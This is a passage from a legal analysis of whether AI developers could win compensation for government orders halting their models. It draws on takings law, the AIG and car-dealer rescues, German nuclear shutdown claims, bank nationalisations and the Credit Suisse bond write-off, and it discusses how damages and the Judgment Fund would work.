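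The landlords were negotiating a settlement by May 2026. Casey (2026) reported in *Landlords who were barred from evicting tenants during COVID* that they hoped for as much as $1.5 billion. Tenants' advocates replied that landlords had already benefited from $46.5 billion in federal rental assistance. Multifamily Dive later counted 2,633 claims and reported that earlier complaints had asked for $26 billion, but one of the landlords' lawyers expected the government to pay about $1 billion.

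### What the landlords' victory offers a developer

*Darby* binds the Court of Federal Claims, where a developer would have to bring a large claim. The Commerce Department regulates exports as part of its ordinary work, and it cited a statute in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic. A court could therefore treat that order as authorised even if it decided that letting a foreigner use a model is not an export.

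Commerce would have a weaker case for good faith than the CDC did, because Congress never extended its order and no court had endorsed its reading of the law. The choice of statute could also affect compensation. The Harvard Law Review essay on the June letter considers whether officials could have used sanctions law instead. That law forbids controls on "informational materials", so if a model's answers count as such materials, an order under it would have violated an explicit prohibition. That would strengthen the developer's argument for cancelling the order but weaken its claim for compensation.

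An order made in bad faith creates a similar problem. If a developer proved that officials had halted its model to punish it, the government could answer that a reprisal is not a good-faith attempt to carry out a statute. Clearer evidence of abuse might therefore weaken the takings claim. Judge Prost expected courts to stop an obviously unlawful occupation quickly, but a young AI company could lose much of its business in a few weeks.

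*Darby* also only partly helps a halted developer, because the landlords claimed only a physical taking. A halted developer does not have to let anyone onto its property, so it would still have to win under the *Penn Central* factors. Not all courts accept even the landlords' argument. A federal judge in Seattle dismissed a suit over state and city eviction bans because rules about landlords and tenants generally are not physical takings, according to Law360's *Wash. Landlords' COVID-19 Eviction Moratorium Suit Tossed*.

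*Darby* also makes the usual division between takings and exactions less clear. In the AIG case, the Court of Federal Claims reasoned in 2015 that if the Federal Reserve had no authority to demand shares, the takings claim "necessarily must fail". Under *Darby*, an act can be unlawful and still be authorised for the purposes of a taking, so an owner might be able to prove both a taking and an exaction. The Federal Circuit did not decide whether an owner can do so. The landlords had pleaded an exaction as an alternative, but told the court it need not consider that claim if their takings claim survived.

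### Cancelling an order without damages

Anthropic's lawsuit over the Pentagon's "supply-chain risk" label shows how much a court can do about an unlawful order without awarding money. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. When Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

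On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). She found that officials had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond, and misused a statute aimed at sabotage. The department undermined its own explanation the day after it completed the designation, when the official who had assessed Anthropic as a threat told the company that they were "very close" to a deal.

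Judge Lin found that Anthropic was entitled to a declaration that the measures were unlawful, an order cancelling the designation, and a permanent injunction. The injunction mattered because cancelling the designation would not stop agencies from carrying out the president's instruction. These remedies did not compensate Anthropic for business it lost before a preliminary injunction blocked the measures in late March.

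To get the permanent injunction, Anthropic produced evidence that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" if they returned. The government pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen, but Judge Lin replied that the preliminary injunction had been protecting the company. A later claim for money would have to separate the harm the injunction prevented from the harm that had already happened.

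The judgment also left the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic, as long as it did so lawfully. MeriTalk reported that the department had completed about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers by June. Winning in court may therefore restore a developer's legal position without bringing back the customer.

The judgment did not end the dispute either. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second statute, and the federal appeals court in Washington had refused in April to suspend that designation (Metz, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*). The government argued that the California ruling did not affect this second designation because the two were separate actions, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't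 overturn risk designation* (2026). Nolan's article on the risks in Anthropic's prospectus reports that a divided appeals panel upheld the label later that month.

A firm that wins may not recover even the cost of its lawsuit. A federal statute can make the government pay a successful opponent's legal fees if the government's position was not substantially justified, but it generally excludes companies worth more than $7 million.

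### Orders that courts can barely review

Judge Lin relied partly on the Administrative Procedure Act, which also lets courts reject badly reasoned decisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export-control decisions from that kind of review, so a developer challenging an order like the June letter could not simply argue that officials had ignored evidence or explained themselves poorly.

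A developer could still argue that the order violated the Constitution. Anthropic won its free speech claim against the Pentagon partly because officials had attacked the company in public. A developer that received only a brief confidential letter would have much less evidence of a hidden motive.

The developer could also argue that the agency had acted entirely outside its powers. In 1988 the D.C. Circuit allowed such a challenge under an earlier export law, although that law made the Commerce Secretary's decision final. In 2025 the Supreme Court limited such claims to cases where an agency has acted entirely beyond its powers and contrary to a specific prohibition in a statute. A developer would have trouble meeting that standard if the dispute was over the meaning of "export". Judge Lin rejected Anthropic's related claim that the president had no power to issue his instruction to the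 agencies.

### Suing over a careless decision

A developer might accept that officials had the power to halt its model but accuse them of negligence, for example in misreading a test. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the United States for some wrongs by its employees, and generally protects those employees from being sued personally. But it excludes claims based on a "discretionary function", meaning a choice that involves a judgement about public policy, even if officials abused their discretion.

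In March 1989, after telephone threats about poisoned fruit, inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reported finding cyanide in two Chilean grapes. The agency stopped imports of Chilean fruit, and growers and importers suffered heavy losses. They sued, blaming careless laboratory work. A federal appeals court rejected their claims in 1995 because the losses came from the FDA commissioner's decision to stop the imports, which was a policy judgement even if faulty tests had influenced it.

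The same protection would probably cover a decision to halt an AI model. Dyk thought the protection would clearly have covered the eviction ban, and he accused the *Darby* majority of letting landlords avoid the limits Congress had placed on tort claims.

The exclusion does not cover a decision if a law or regulation left officials no choice. If a statute required an agency to repeat a test before issuing an order, and the agency did not, a developer could argue that officials had no discretion to skip it. The developer would still need to show that a private person who acted similarly would be liable under state law. Claims for carelessness could therefore be easier under a halt statute with precise procedures, but would be nearly impossible under one that required officials to use their best judgement.

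### Customers of a halted firm

Customers face every obstacle that the developer does, and they also have to show that the government took something from them. Omnia lost a contract for cheap steel in the First World War when officials told the steelmaker not to fulfil it and threatened to take over its plant if it tried. In *Omnia v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court accepted that the contract was property, but found that the government had frustrated the contract rather than taken it, because the government had not stepped into Omnia's place as the buyer.

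The Federal Circuit applied the same distinction in 2008. Huntleigh, a security company, had screened airline passengers until Congress gave the work to federal employees after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Huntleigh lost its contracts with the airlines and claimed a taking. The court rejected the claim because the government had not taken over the contracts, only made them worthless by doing the work itself.

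A customer has a stronger claim to compensation if it owns a right to what the government takes. During the First World War, the government requisitioned all the power that a company could generate at Niagara Falls. A paper mill that owned a right to draw water from the company's canal had to close for months. The Supreme Court awarded the mill compensation in 1931 because the government had taken water that the mill had a right to use.

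A business that pays to send questions to an AI model is in Omnia's position when officials halt the model. A business that leased specific computers might be more like the paper mill if the government seized those computers for its own use. Most customers, including the small legal software company that sued in June 2026, only buy access. They might ask the developer for a refund, but contracts commonly excuse a supplier whose service becomes illegal.

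A developer's customers may together lose more than the developer does. A hospital that has to replace a model it uses every day must pay for new software, staff training and further testing, and none of these costs appears in the developer's accounts. The customers could not easily sue the government for negligence, because the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims for interference with contract rights.

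### Agreeing to an official request

Officials often ask a company to act before they order it to. A company that agrees may weaken its claim, because the Takings Clause concerns what the government compels. The Supreme Court relied on this point in 1992, when owners of mobile home parks challenged rent control. The owners had chosen to rent out their land, so the government had not forced tenants on them. *Darby* had a different result because the landlords wanted to evict their tenants and the government stopped them.

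A government warning alone does not entitle a firm to compensation, even if it ruins the business. In 2008 the FDA advised Americans to avoid certain raw tomatoes during a salmonella outbreak, and sales collapsed. Investigators later traced the outbreak mainly to hot peppers. Tomato growers claimed a taking, but the Federal Circuit ruled against them in 2015 because the FDA had never restricted what they could do with their crop. An AI developer that withdrew a model after a public warning, without being ordered or threatened, would probably lose for the same reason.

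A company's agreement may not rule out compensation if the government obtained it by threat. In 2009 the government made cost cuts a condition of rescuing General Motors and Chrysler, and the carmakers ended many of their dealers' franchises. The dealers sued the government. In 2014 the Federal Circuit distinguished coercion from persuasion and held that the dealers might have a claim if officials had coerced the carmakers.

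AIG's board voted to accept the government's rescue under enormous pressure. The Court of Federal Claims described a "complete mismatch of negotiating leverage" and noted that courts disagree about whether a board has a real choice when the alternative is bankruptcy. The court also ruled that AIG's consent made no difference, but that ruling no longer stands.

A developer that withdraws a working product has a better argument that it was coerced than AIG had. AIG was already about to fail and had no right to a loan, so officials threatened only to withhold help. Officials who say "withdraw the model or we will ban it" are threatening a business that would otherwise continue. But AIG's loss at least resembled an exaction, because the government received shares and later sold them, whereas a developer that withdraws a model gives the government nothing.

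Whether cooperation forfeits the claim therefore depends largely on what officials said would happen if the company refused. Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic is an unusually clear example of pressure because it set a deadline and named the penalties. If Anthropic had given in, the government would also have gained something of value, the right to use Anthropic's models in ways the company had refused to sell. Most requests are vaguer, so the two sides may later disagree about whether a telephone call was a threat, and the company would have to prove that it was.

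The June 2026 halt shows how this rule could reward companies that cooperate less. Before the administration sent Anthropic a formal letter, it asked the company to fix or withdraw Fable 5, according to David Sacks, the former White House adviser. If Anthropic had withdrawn the model then, the government could have called the loss voluntary, so waiting for the letter left the company with a better claim. A developer worried about compensation would have a reason to ask for a written order, even if it privately agreed that the model should come down at once.

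Congress could remove that incentive by treating withdrawal at an agency's written request as compliance with an order. Without such a rule, a developer could comply but state in writing that it did so only because of the threat. The match manufacturer won in 1884 without a formal protest, but a written one would still be useful evidence. A developer should also read any agreement that ends a halt, since it may contain a promise not to sue.

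### Recent government stakes in companies

In August 2025, two weeks after President Trump publicly demanded the resignation of Intel's chief executive, Intel sold the US government 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each. The government paid the total of about $8.9 billion with federal grants that Intel had already won but not yet received. The government also gave up its rights to reclaim an earlier grant or share in profits from it.

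The government has since acquired other stakes. In autumn 2025 it obtained warrants for 5% of Lithium Americas, a mining company, and 5% of its main project, while renegotiating a federal loan of more than $2 billion. This deal is more like AIG's than Intel's was, because the government received equity under the terms of a loan.

No court appears to have applied *Starr* to these stakes. If one did, Intel's ordinary shareholders would face the same objection that AIG's shareholders faced, that a claim over the price of new shares belongs to the company. Intel's directors approved the deal and have little reason to sue a shareholder that also regulates Intel's exports.

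A company that sued would have to show that the law did not allow officials to ask for shares. Critics have questioned whether the 2022 act that funded Intel's grants allowed this. Even if it did not, *Starr* does not establish that Intel could recover its shares, because the appeal court never decided whether the Federal Reserve had acted unlawfully or whether AIG's consent mattered. Intel was also under less pressure than AIG. Trump's demand seriously threatened its chief executive, but the company was not hours from bankruptcy.

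### Germany's nuclear shutdown after Fukushima

German law allows damages for unlawful official acts, so it is a useful test of whether closing the gap in American law would be enough to get halted firms paid.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused a nuclear disaster at Fukushima in Japan. Within days, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government and the German states with nuclear plants agreed to shut the country's seven oldest reactors for three months while experts reviewed their safety. An eighth, already offline, stayed closed. The states issued the orders under a law that let regulators stop a plant because of a danger to life, health or property.

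The energy company RWE challenged the order against its Biblis plant in Hesse. In February 2013 the state's highest administrative court ruled the order unlawful because officials had not given RWE a hearing or established the kind of danger the law required. In December the Federal Administrative Court refused to allow an appeal. RWE then claimed €235 million in damages from Hesse and the federal government.

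Its competitor E.ON obeyed the orders against two of its reactors without challenging them, and later claimed about €380 million. A court in Hanover dismissed that claim in July 2016. Under German law, people cannot recover damages for an official's wrongful act if they carelessly failed to use a legal remedy that would have prevented the loss. The court reasoned that if E.ON had sued at once, its challenge would normally have suspended the orders and allowed the reactors to keep running. A court in Bonn had rejected a claim by another operator, EnBW, on similar grounds that April.

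RWE sued promptly but did not restart Biblis while its challenge was pending. It dropped its damages claim without winning an award when the operators reached a wider agreement with the government over paying for nuclear waste.

E.ON lost for much the same reason that Dyk criticized the American landlords, who he said had waited for their losses to grow. The German rule gives companies a reason to challenge a bad order early, when a court can still limit the damage, but it also penalizes them for cooperating in an emergency. Few executives would have wanted to fight to keep an old reactor open in the week after Fukushima, and an AI developer might be as reluctant to fight a shutdown after a serious accident involving its model. The rule would be harsher in a country where suing does not automatically suspend the order.

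The operators had more success challenging the permanent phase-out. In late 2010 parliament had extended the reactors' operating lives by an average of 12 years. In August 2011 it reversed the extension, closed the eight halted reactors for good, and set closing dates for the other nine, the last at the end of 2022.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of that law in December 2016. It held that the phase-out was not an expropriation, because the state had not acquired the companies' property. But it also held that a restriction on property can be unconstitutional if it burdens some owners excessively without compensating them. An American court might have ended its analysis at the first holding, or weighed the loss under *Penn Central*.

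The court found two such burdens. An earlier phase-out agreement had guaranteed the companies the right to generate fixed amounts of electricity, but the new closing dates left RWE and the Swedish company Vattenfall unable to generate all of theirs. Some companies had also invested in their plants after the 2010 extension, relying on a promise that parliament withdrew within months. The court did not require compensation for the extra years of operation that the extension had granted.

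Parliament's first attempt at a compensation law failed, and in 2020 the court told it to try again. In March 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.43 billion in total. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion and dropped an international arbitration claim against Germany. The other three companies had all claimed damages for the 2011 halt as well:

| Company | Claim over the 2011 halt | Result of that claim | 2021 payment for the phase-out |
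|---|---|---|---|
| RWE | €235 million | Dropped without an award | €880 million |
| E.ON | About €380 million | Dismissed | €42.5 million |
| EnBW | About €260 million | Dismissed | €80 million |

The operators therefore recovered nothing in court for an order that judges had found unlawful in RWE's case, but received billions for a law that was mostly valid. The later payments rested on unusually specific promises by the state that the companies could produce a fixed amount of electricity. No government has promised an AI developer that it may run a model for a set time or sell a set amount of access. A developer with such a promise in a licence or contract would have a much better claim if officials broke it.

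## How to measure what the firm lost

A firm that proves its case against the government still has to prove how much it lost. That amount depends on the baseline, meaning what the claimant would have had without the government action it challenges. In the AIG case, the claimant sought tens of billions of dollars, but the trial judge awarded nothing because of the baseline he chose.

### Why AIG's shareholders won and received nothing

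In 2015, Judge Wheeler found that the Federal Reserve had illegally exacted AIG's equity. To decide what AIG's shareholders had lost, he borrowed a rule from takings law that compensation depends on the owner's loss, not the government's gain. He then considered what the shares would have been worth if the government had done nothing.

The U.S. Court of Federal Claims found that without the rescue, AIG would have filed for bankruptcy, probably within days. Regulators would have seized its insurance subsidiaries to protect policyholders, and lenders would have had first claim on whatever remained. A lawyer who had advised the government said that shareholders would be paid only after everyone else. Other evidence showed that shareholders in large American bankruptcies typically recover nothing.

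The rescue left AIG's shareholders better off than bankruptcy would have. A financial adviser had told the board that 20% of something was better than 100% of nothing, and Judge Wheeler reached the same conclusion.

Judge Wheeler wrote that AIG's shareholders would "most likely" have lost everything in a bankruptcy, but his award of zero damages treated that loss as certain. Shares in a failing company usually trade above zero because investors see some chance that it will survive. In September 2008, though, much of the chance they saw probably depended on a government rescue.

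The judge called it "troubling" that, under his ruling, the government would pay nothing for what he considered plain violations of the Federal Reserve Act. He wrote that when the government saves a company with an emergency loan, "it can essentially impose whatever terms it wishes without fear of reprisal". He thought common sense favoured giving shareholders the $22.7 billion the government had made from selling the stock, but he did not believe the case law allowed it, and Starr had not based its claim on that money.

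### The same loan on lawful terms

Starr sought the value of the stock the government received. Its expert, S. P. Kothari, started with AIG's closing price of $3.31 on 24 September 2008, the first trading day when the public knew all the important terms. He multiplied it by 14.691 billion shares, a figure that counts the government's stake as if it were already common stock. That valued the whole company at $48.6 billion and the government's 79.9% at $38.9 billion. After deducting for certain other securities, he reached $35.4 billion.

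Much of this figure depended on the choice of date. AIG and its consultant KPMG valued the same stake at $23 billion, using the share price of $2.05 from the time of the first, non-binding terms. Starr argued for the later date because AIG was not obliged to hand over equity until it signed the credit agreement on 22 September.

Judge Wheeler objected that the $3.31 price already reflected the government's $85 billion loan. He cited a 1949 Supreme Court decision that the government should not have to pay for value it created. Starr's figure makes sense only if the right comparison is with a loan for which AIG gave up no equity.

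The post-war cases about fees for ship sales support that comparison. The agency could have refused to approve the sales, so a seller who paid the unlawful fee was still better off than with no approval. The court ordered the fees returned anyway. In effect, it compared the seller's position with what it would have been if the agency had approved the sale on lawful terms. If AIG's shareholders had received the same treatment, they could have kept the benefit of the loan and recovered the value of the equity.

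The bankruptcy baseline is also defensible, because AIG had no right to a loan. Officials might have refused to risk $85 billion for interest alone. But they believed that AIG's collapse would do more damage than Lehman's, so they might well have lent the money without taking shares. A court using Starr's baseline would have to decide whether officials would have done so.

The *Harvard Law Review* comment *Starr International Co. v. United States* suggests a way to avoid that question. A week after Judge Wheeler's ruling, the Supreme Court decided the raisin growers' case. The government wanted the growers' compensation to reflect the higher prices its scheme had produced, but the Court preferred the simpler rule of paying the raisins' market value when the government took them. Under that rule, Starr would only have to prove what AIG's stock was worth when the government acquired it. The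 comparison is imperfect because the scheme only supported the price of raisins, while AIG's shares might have had no value without the loan.

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Shareholders' position compared with bankruptcy | $0 |
| Government's proceeds from the shares, by Judge Wheeler's figure | $22.7 billion |
| Market value of the government's stake on 24 September 2008, by Starr's calculation | $35.4 billion |

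Judge Wheeler's decision to award nothing is no longer a precedent, but he took his test from an earlier Federal Circuit decision that still binds trial judges.

### Car dealers who lost their franchises

That decision came in the car dealers' lawsuit over the 2009 rescues. According to Firestone's *Opinion Denying Government's Motion to Dismiss*, the government agreed to provide $30 billion to General Motors and $8 billion to Chrysler. In return, the two companies ended 2,243 dealerships (Law Journal Newsletters, 2015).

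In *A&D Auto Sales, Inc. v. United States* (2014), the Federal Circuit held that the dealers had not properly alleged a loss, because without government money the carmakers might have collapsed and made every franchise worthless. The dealers had to allege that the carmakers would have avoided bankruptcy without help, or that the franchises would have kept some value in bankruptcy. The court let them amend their complaints to say so, according to Justia's page on the case.

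A dealer was more likely to pass this test than an AIG shareholder. A buyer of a bankrupt carmaker's factories may still need dealers to sell the cars, while shareholders are paid last in a bankruptcy.

Law Journal Newsletters described the test slightly differently, as a comparison with a world in which the government did not require the carmakers to end the dealerships. If the carmakers still receive the rescue money in that world, almost any dealer with a profitable franchise has suffered a loss. The Federal Circuit's reasoning suggests a comparison that is harder on dealers, with a world in which the government did not intervene.

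After the Court of Federal Claims refused to dismiss the amended claims, the Chrysler dealers' case went to trial, and the court ruled against them in 2019. It found that the government had not coerced Chrysler, and that the dealers had not proved their franchises would otherwise have had any value. The Federal Circuit upheld the ruling because the dealers had not proved that value, and it did not address coercion. The dealers then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The US Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* argued against review, and the Court did not take the case.

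In *Colonial Chevrolet Co., Inc., et al. v. The United States* (2018), a US Court of Federal Claims judge refused to decide the General Motors dealers' claims without a trial because important facts were in dispute.

The test is hard for dealers to meet because they have to show what would have happened in a bankruptcy that never took place. The government does not have to show that the dealers would have lost everything.

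### Nationalised banks in Britain and the Netherlands

Judge Wheeler had to choose a baseline after the event, but the British Parliament wrote one into law when it nationalised Northern Rock. The mortgage bank had relied on Bank of England loans since depositors rushed to withdraw their savings in September 2007. The government took it over in February 2008 under a new statute that provided for compensating its shareholders. Under the statute, the valuer had to assume that the state had withdrawn all its support and would provide no more.

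On those assumptions, the independent valuer valued the shares at nothing. Shareholders complained that the bank's assets were worth more than its debts and that the state would keep the difference. The English courts rejected their challenge, and the European Court of Human Rights dismissed their complaint in 2012. The judges were concerned that paying shareholders would create moral hazard.

The baseline was at least clear, but Parliament set it when the government was about to acquire the bank and would gain from a low valuation. A rule passed before any particular bank was in trouble would have been easier to trust.

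In the Netherlands, measuring the loss against a bankruptcy baseline led to a large award. The Dutch state nationalised the bank and insurer SNS Reaal in February 2013, taking its shares and its subordinated debt, which ranks behind ordinary debts. It offered nothing for either. A specialist chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal appointed experts to work out what would have happened without the nationalisation.

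The court concluded in 2021 that SNS Reaal would have gone bankrupt and that its shareholders were owed no compensation. But it found that holders of subordinated debt would have recovered part of their money in the bankruptcy, and awarded them about €805 million plus interest. Compensation based on a hypothetical bankruptcy can therefore be more than zero, depending on what the company owned and where the claimant ranked in the order of repayment.

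### No creditor worse off than in liquidation

After the financial crisis, the European Union and Britain adopted a similar baseline for failing banks. Authorities can put a bank into resolution, a procedure in which they keep its essential services running and impose losses on its investors. An independent valuer later estimates what each group of investors would have received in an ordinary insolvency, and must disregard any extraordinary state support. Under a rule known as "no creditor worse off", a group that received less than this estimate is entitled to the difference.

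Suppose a bank owes a group of bondholders €100 million. They receive €25 million in the resolution, but would have received €40 million in insolvency. Under the rule, they get another €15 million. If they would have received only €20 million in insolvency, they get nothing more, even if the rescue created billions in value for others.

In June 2017 European authorities wiped out the shareholders and junior bondholders of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank, and sold it to Santander for one euro. A valuer found that these investors would have recovered nothing in insolvency, so the authorities refused them compensation in 2020. An EU court upheld the refusal in 2023. A 2010 American law similarly guarantees creditors of large financial companies at least what they would have received in liquidation.

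Under the rule, investors know in advance how courts will measure their losses, and they cannot profit from public support. But the rule would not have resolved Judge Wheeler's worry, because officials could still impose harsh or even unlawful terms on a failing firm without owing its investors anything.

### The Credit Suisse bonds

Credit Suisse was taken over without that kind of procedure. On Sunday 19 March 2023, Swiss authorities announced that its rival UBS would buy it, and the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, ordered Credit Suisse to write off Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds with a face value of about 16.5 billion Swiss francs. Banks issue AT1 bonds to absorb losses in a crisis. Bondholders normally rank ahead of shareholders, but the shareholders received UBS shares and the AT1 bondholders received nothing.

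According to the Federal Administrative Court's *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* (2025), about 3,000 people appealed against FINMA's order to write off Credit Suisse's AT1 bonds. In a test case on 1 October 2025, the court revoked the order. It found that the bond contracts' conditions for a write-off had not been met, because Credit Suisse was short of cash but still had enough capital. It also held that the government's emergency ordinance gave FINMA no valid authority and violated the constitution in several ways.

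The court has not decided whether to reverse the write-off, so the bondholders have won no money. The baseline for measuring their loss would probably be the same takeover with the bonds intact, which could entitle them to the full 16.5 billion francs. But CDBF's *The Federal Administrative Court rules that depreciation is contrary to the law* (2025), a commentary from a Swiss banking law centre, points out that without the write-off, UBS might have refused to buy the bank unless the state offered a larger guarantee.

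Before that weekend, the bonds traded at roughly 30% of face value, or about 5 billion francs in total. Even this price partly reflected speculation about a takeover. CDBF thinks a court might find that the bonds would have been worthless if the merger had failed, because the realistic alternative was a temporary nationalisation that would also have required writing them off. As with AIG, the amount could be anything from nothing to the full claim.

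FINMA appealed to the Federal Supreme Court, and the other bondholders' cases are on hold until the court rules. The appeal was still pending on 22 October 2026, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026).

The Federal Supreme Court sided with the government in two other decisions. In one, described in *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger* (Feller and Frey, 2026), it dismissed a claim for damages against the state over the merger and upheld the use of emergency powers. In the other, it upheld the cancellation of Credit Suisse managers' bonuses. Bilanz reports that the judges criticised the Federal Administrative Court for reading the law too narrowly in the bonus case.

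*Notrecht und Rechtsstaat* (Chervet and Schank, 2026) reports that legal scholars have made a similar criticism of the bond ruling, which many consider too formalistic. But the bonus decision does not settle the bond case, because a bonus is extra pay for managers of a bank that needed rescuing, while the bondholders were outside investors whose contracts set out when they could lose their money.

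### A halt brings no rescue to set against the loss

In each of these rescues, the state could argue that the claimants would have lost everything without its help. The natural baseline for a healthy AI developer under a halt order is that it would have gone on selling its model, so a comparison with liquidation would make no sense.

Suppose a model earns $50 million a day and officials halt it for 18 days, so the developer loses $900 million in sales. Some customers switch to the developer's older models and spend $540 million on them. The developer also saves $100 million in computing costs, so its actual loss is $260 million.

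The $260 million figure holds only if the model would otherwise have stayed on the market for all 18 days. If the developer would have withdrawn it for repair after five days anyway, the order caused only the first five days of losses, or about $72 million if the losses were spread evenly. If the model could never lawfully have run, the developer lost nothing that it was entitled to earn.

| What would have happened without the order | Developer's loss |
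|---|---|
| The model stays on sale for all 18 days | $260 million |
| The developer withdraws it for repair after five days | About $72 million |
| The law forbids the model to run at all | $0 |

The two sides would argue about every number. If the older models cost half as much, as Anthropic's did in June 2026, and every customer switched to them and bought the same amount of text, customers would have spent $450 million instead of $540 million, and the developer's loss would be $350 million.

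The date of a repair would be even harder to settle. The government could argue that a responsible company would have withdrawn Fable 5 while it built the new classifier. Anthropic could reply that it would have kept selling the model because it thought the danger was small. The court would have to decide how dangerous the model was before it could choose a baseline.

The government might also claim that the halt helped the developer by preventing an accident. If the model had a 1% chance during those 18 days of causing harm that would have cost the developer $10 billion in damages, the halt saved it an expected $100 million. Subtracting that from $260 million leaves $160 million. But the government would need good evidence for the 1% estimate.

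### Lost lead and interrupted training

A developer may care more about falling behind its rivals than about losing 18 days of sales. Suppose its model earns $50 million a day while it is the best available and $30 million a day once a rival catches up. If the rival's model arrives on the same date with or without the halt, the developer loses 18 days at $50 million a day. The calculation of lost sales already includes that amount, so paying separately for the lost lead would count the same money twice.

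The developer loses more if the halt helps the rival catch up sooner, or if customers leave for good. Losing customers who bring in $1 million of profit a day would cost $365 million over the following year, more than the halt itself. The developer would have to show that the customers left because of the order and not because a better model came out.

A firm's share price offers a rough estimate of long-term damage, since investors try to take future sales into account. But prices also move for other reasons. After the June 2026 halt, FutureSearch raised its central forecast of Anthropic's market value from $1.05 trillion to $1.09 trillion, because SpaceX's successful share sale had raised valuations across the industry. Comparing the forecasts before and after the halt would suggest that the halt added $40 billion to Anthropic's value. A better comparison would use similar companies to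 estimate how Anthropic's value would have changed without the halt.

Pausing a training run may destroy little work, but the developer still has to pay for the idle chips. If they cost $5 million a day, an 18-day pause costs $90 million. If the developer can earn $60 million by using the chips to serve customers during the pause, its loss falls to $30 million.

The delay to the finished model could cost far more but is harder to prove, because nobody knows how well a half-trained model will perform or what customers will pay for it. A developer that restarted the run could show a court how the model eventually sold, though the market might have changed by then.

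### Whether courts pay for lost profits

Even a careful estimate of lost profits may be of limited use in an American takings case. In the Federal Circuit's *Ablan v. United States* (2025), the owners of homes flooded behind two Houston dams could recover the value of belongings and buildings that the water destroyed, and payment for the government's permanent right to flood their land. But a landlord could not recover the rent he lost while his flats were uninhabitable, because lost business profits are not compensable.

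The court relied on an earlier case about flooded farms, in which farmers could recover the value of crops the water had destroyed, but not the income they had expected from seeds they had not yet planted. By that reasoning, a developer might recover the value of a partly trained model that officials destroyed, but not the profits from a later model it never got to train.

The Houston court also deducted the disaster aid some owners had already received for the same belongings, so they would not collect twice. If Congress made interim payments to a halted developer, a court would probably deduct those too.

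Profits can still affect the award indirectly, because buyers pay more for property that earns more. When the government takes property temporarily, courts usually award what renting it would have cost. Suppose officials seize 100,000 AI chips for 18 days, and similar chips rent for $3 an hour each. The rent comes to about $130 million, whatever the developer had planned to do with the chips.

A halted model has no such market price, because leading developers sell access to their models and rarely rent out a whole one. An expert could estimate what another company would pay to control the model for 18 days, but would base the estimate largely on the model's likely profits. The government would object that this was in effect a claim for lost profits.

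The wartime laundry's owner recovered compensation for lost customers, but only because the government had taken over the plant. If officials seized an AI developer's data centre, the developer could make a similar argument. A developer that was only ordered to halt would keep its business and could still serve customers with its other models, so it would have more trouble persuading a court to award even the $260 million.

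## Whether the risk of paying makes officials slower to act

An official deciding whether to halt an AI model can't know in advance how much a court might award its developer. If the risk of a multibillion-dollar bill made officials hesitate during a real emergency, a right to compensation could do great harm.

The fear of lawsuits that might make officials slower to act combines several fears. Officials might have to pay out of their own pockets, or the government might have to pay. A court might declare the order illegal even if nobody has to pay, and the public might blame whoever gave it. American law shields officials from nearly all personal liability and usually protects their agency's budget too. It offers much less protection against a finding of illegality, and none against public blame.

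### Who pays when the government loses

The Federal Tort Claims Act already protects officials from most personal lawsuits for carelessness. A developer might still try to sue them personally for an alleged violation of the Constitution. The Supreme Court first allowed such suits against federal officers in 1971, but in recent years it has refused to extend them to new kinds of cases. Officials also have qualified immunity, which protects them unless they broke a rule that was already clearly established. Courts have decided almost nothing about halting AI models, so few such rules exist.

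Judges developed official immunity largely because they expected liability to make officials timid. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1949 that the burden of a trial would "dampen the ardor of all but the most resolute". But even officials who lose in court seldom pay the damages themselves. In *Police Indemnification*, Schwartz (2014) studied civil rights cases against police officers in 44 large American jurisdictions. The officers personally paid about 0.02% of the more than $730 million that claimants received, and their employers paid nearly all the rest.

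AIG's shareholders sued institutions. One shareholder, Starr, sued the New York Fed separately for breaching duties it allegedly owed the shareholders, and lost, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit noted. The main case was against the United States, so the Treasury would have paid any award.

That money would normally have come from the Judgment Fund, a standing appropriation that Congress created in 1956. Before then, Congress generally had to vote money for each judgment. The fund at first covered only judgments up to $100,000, but Congress removed the limit in 1977, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Authority to Restrict Monetary Civil Settlements*.

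Agencies rarely have to repay the fund. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists two exceptions, for certain contract disputes and for discrimination or retaliation claims. An award for a taking falls under neither exception, so an agency that halted a developer would ordinarily keep its whole budget even if the developer won billions.

Congress might accidentally make officials more worried about paying compensation if it promised compensation in a halt statute but set aside too little money than if it promised nothing. The Judgment Fund can pay only if no other money is legally available. If the statute gave the agency a small compensation budget and an award exceeded it, the agency could not use the fund to cover the difference. It would have to ask Congress for more, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Understanding the Judgment Fund*.

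The fund paid out about $60 billion between 2008 and 2025. The $35.4 billion that Starr's expert calculated is more than half of that, so an award that large would have attracted attention in the White House and Congress. Officials might fear that attention even if their own agency paid nothing.

The fund can also make it easier for an administration to spend money on its policies. In 2026 the Trump administration used it to buy out offshore wind leases in four deals worth about $1.9 billion. Taxpayers for Common Sense questions whether these payments qualified, since nobody had filed a lawsuit. An administration that wanted to stop an AI developer might likewise settle with the company without asking Congress for the money.

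### Going ahead with the AIG loan

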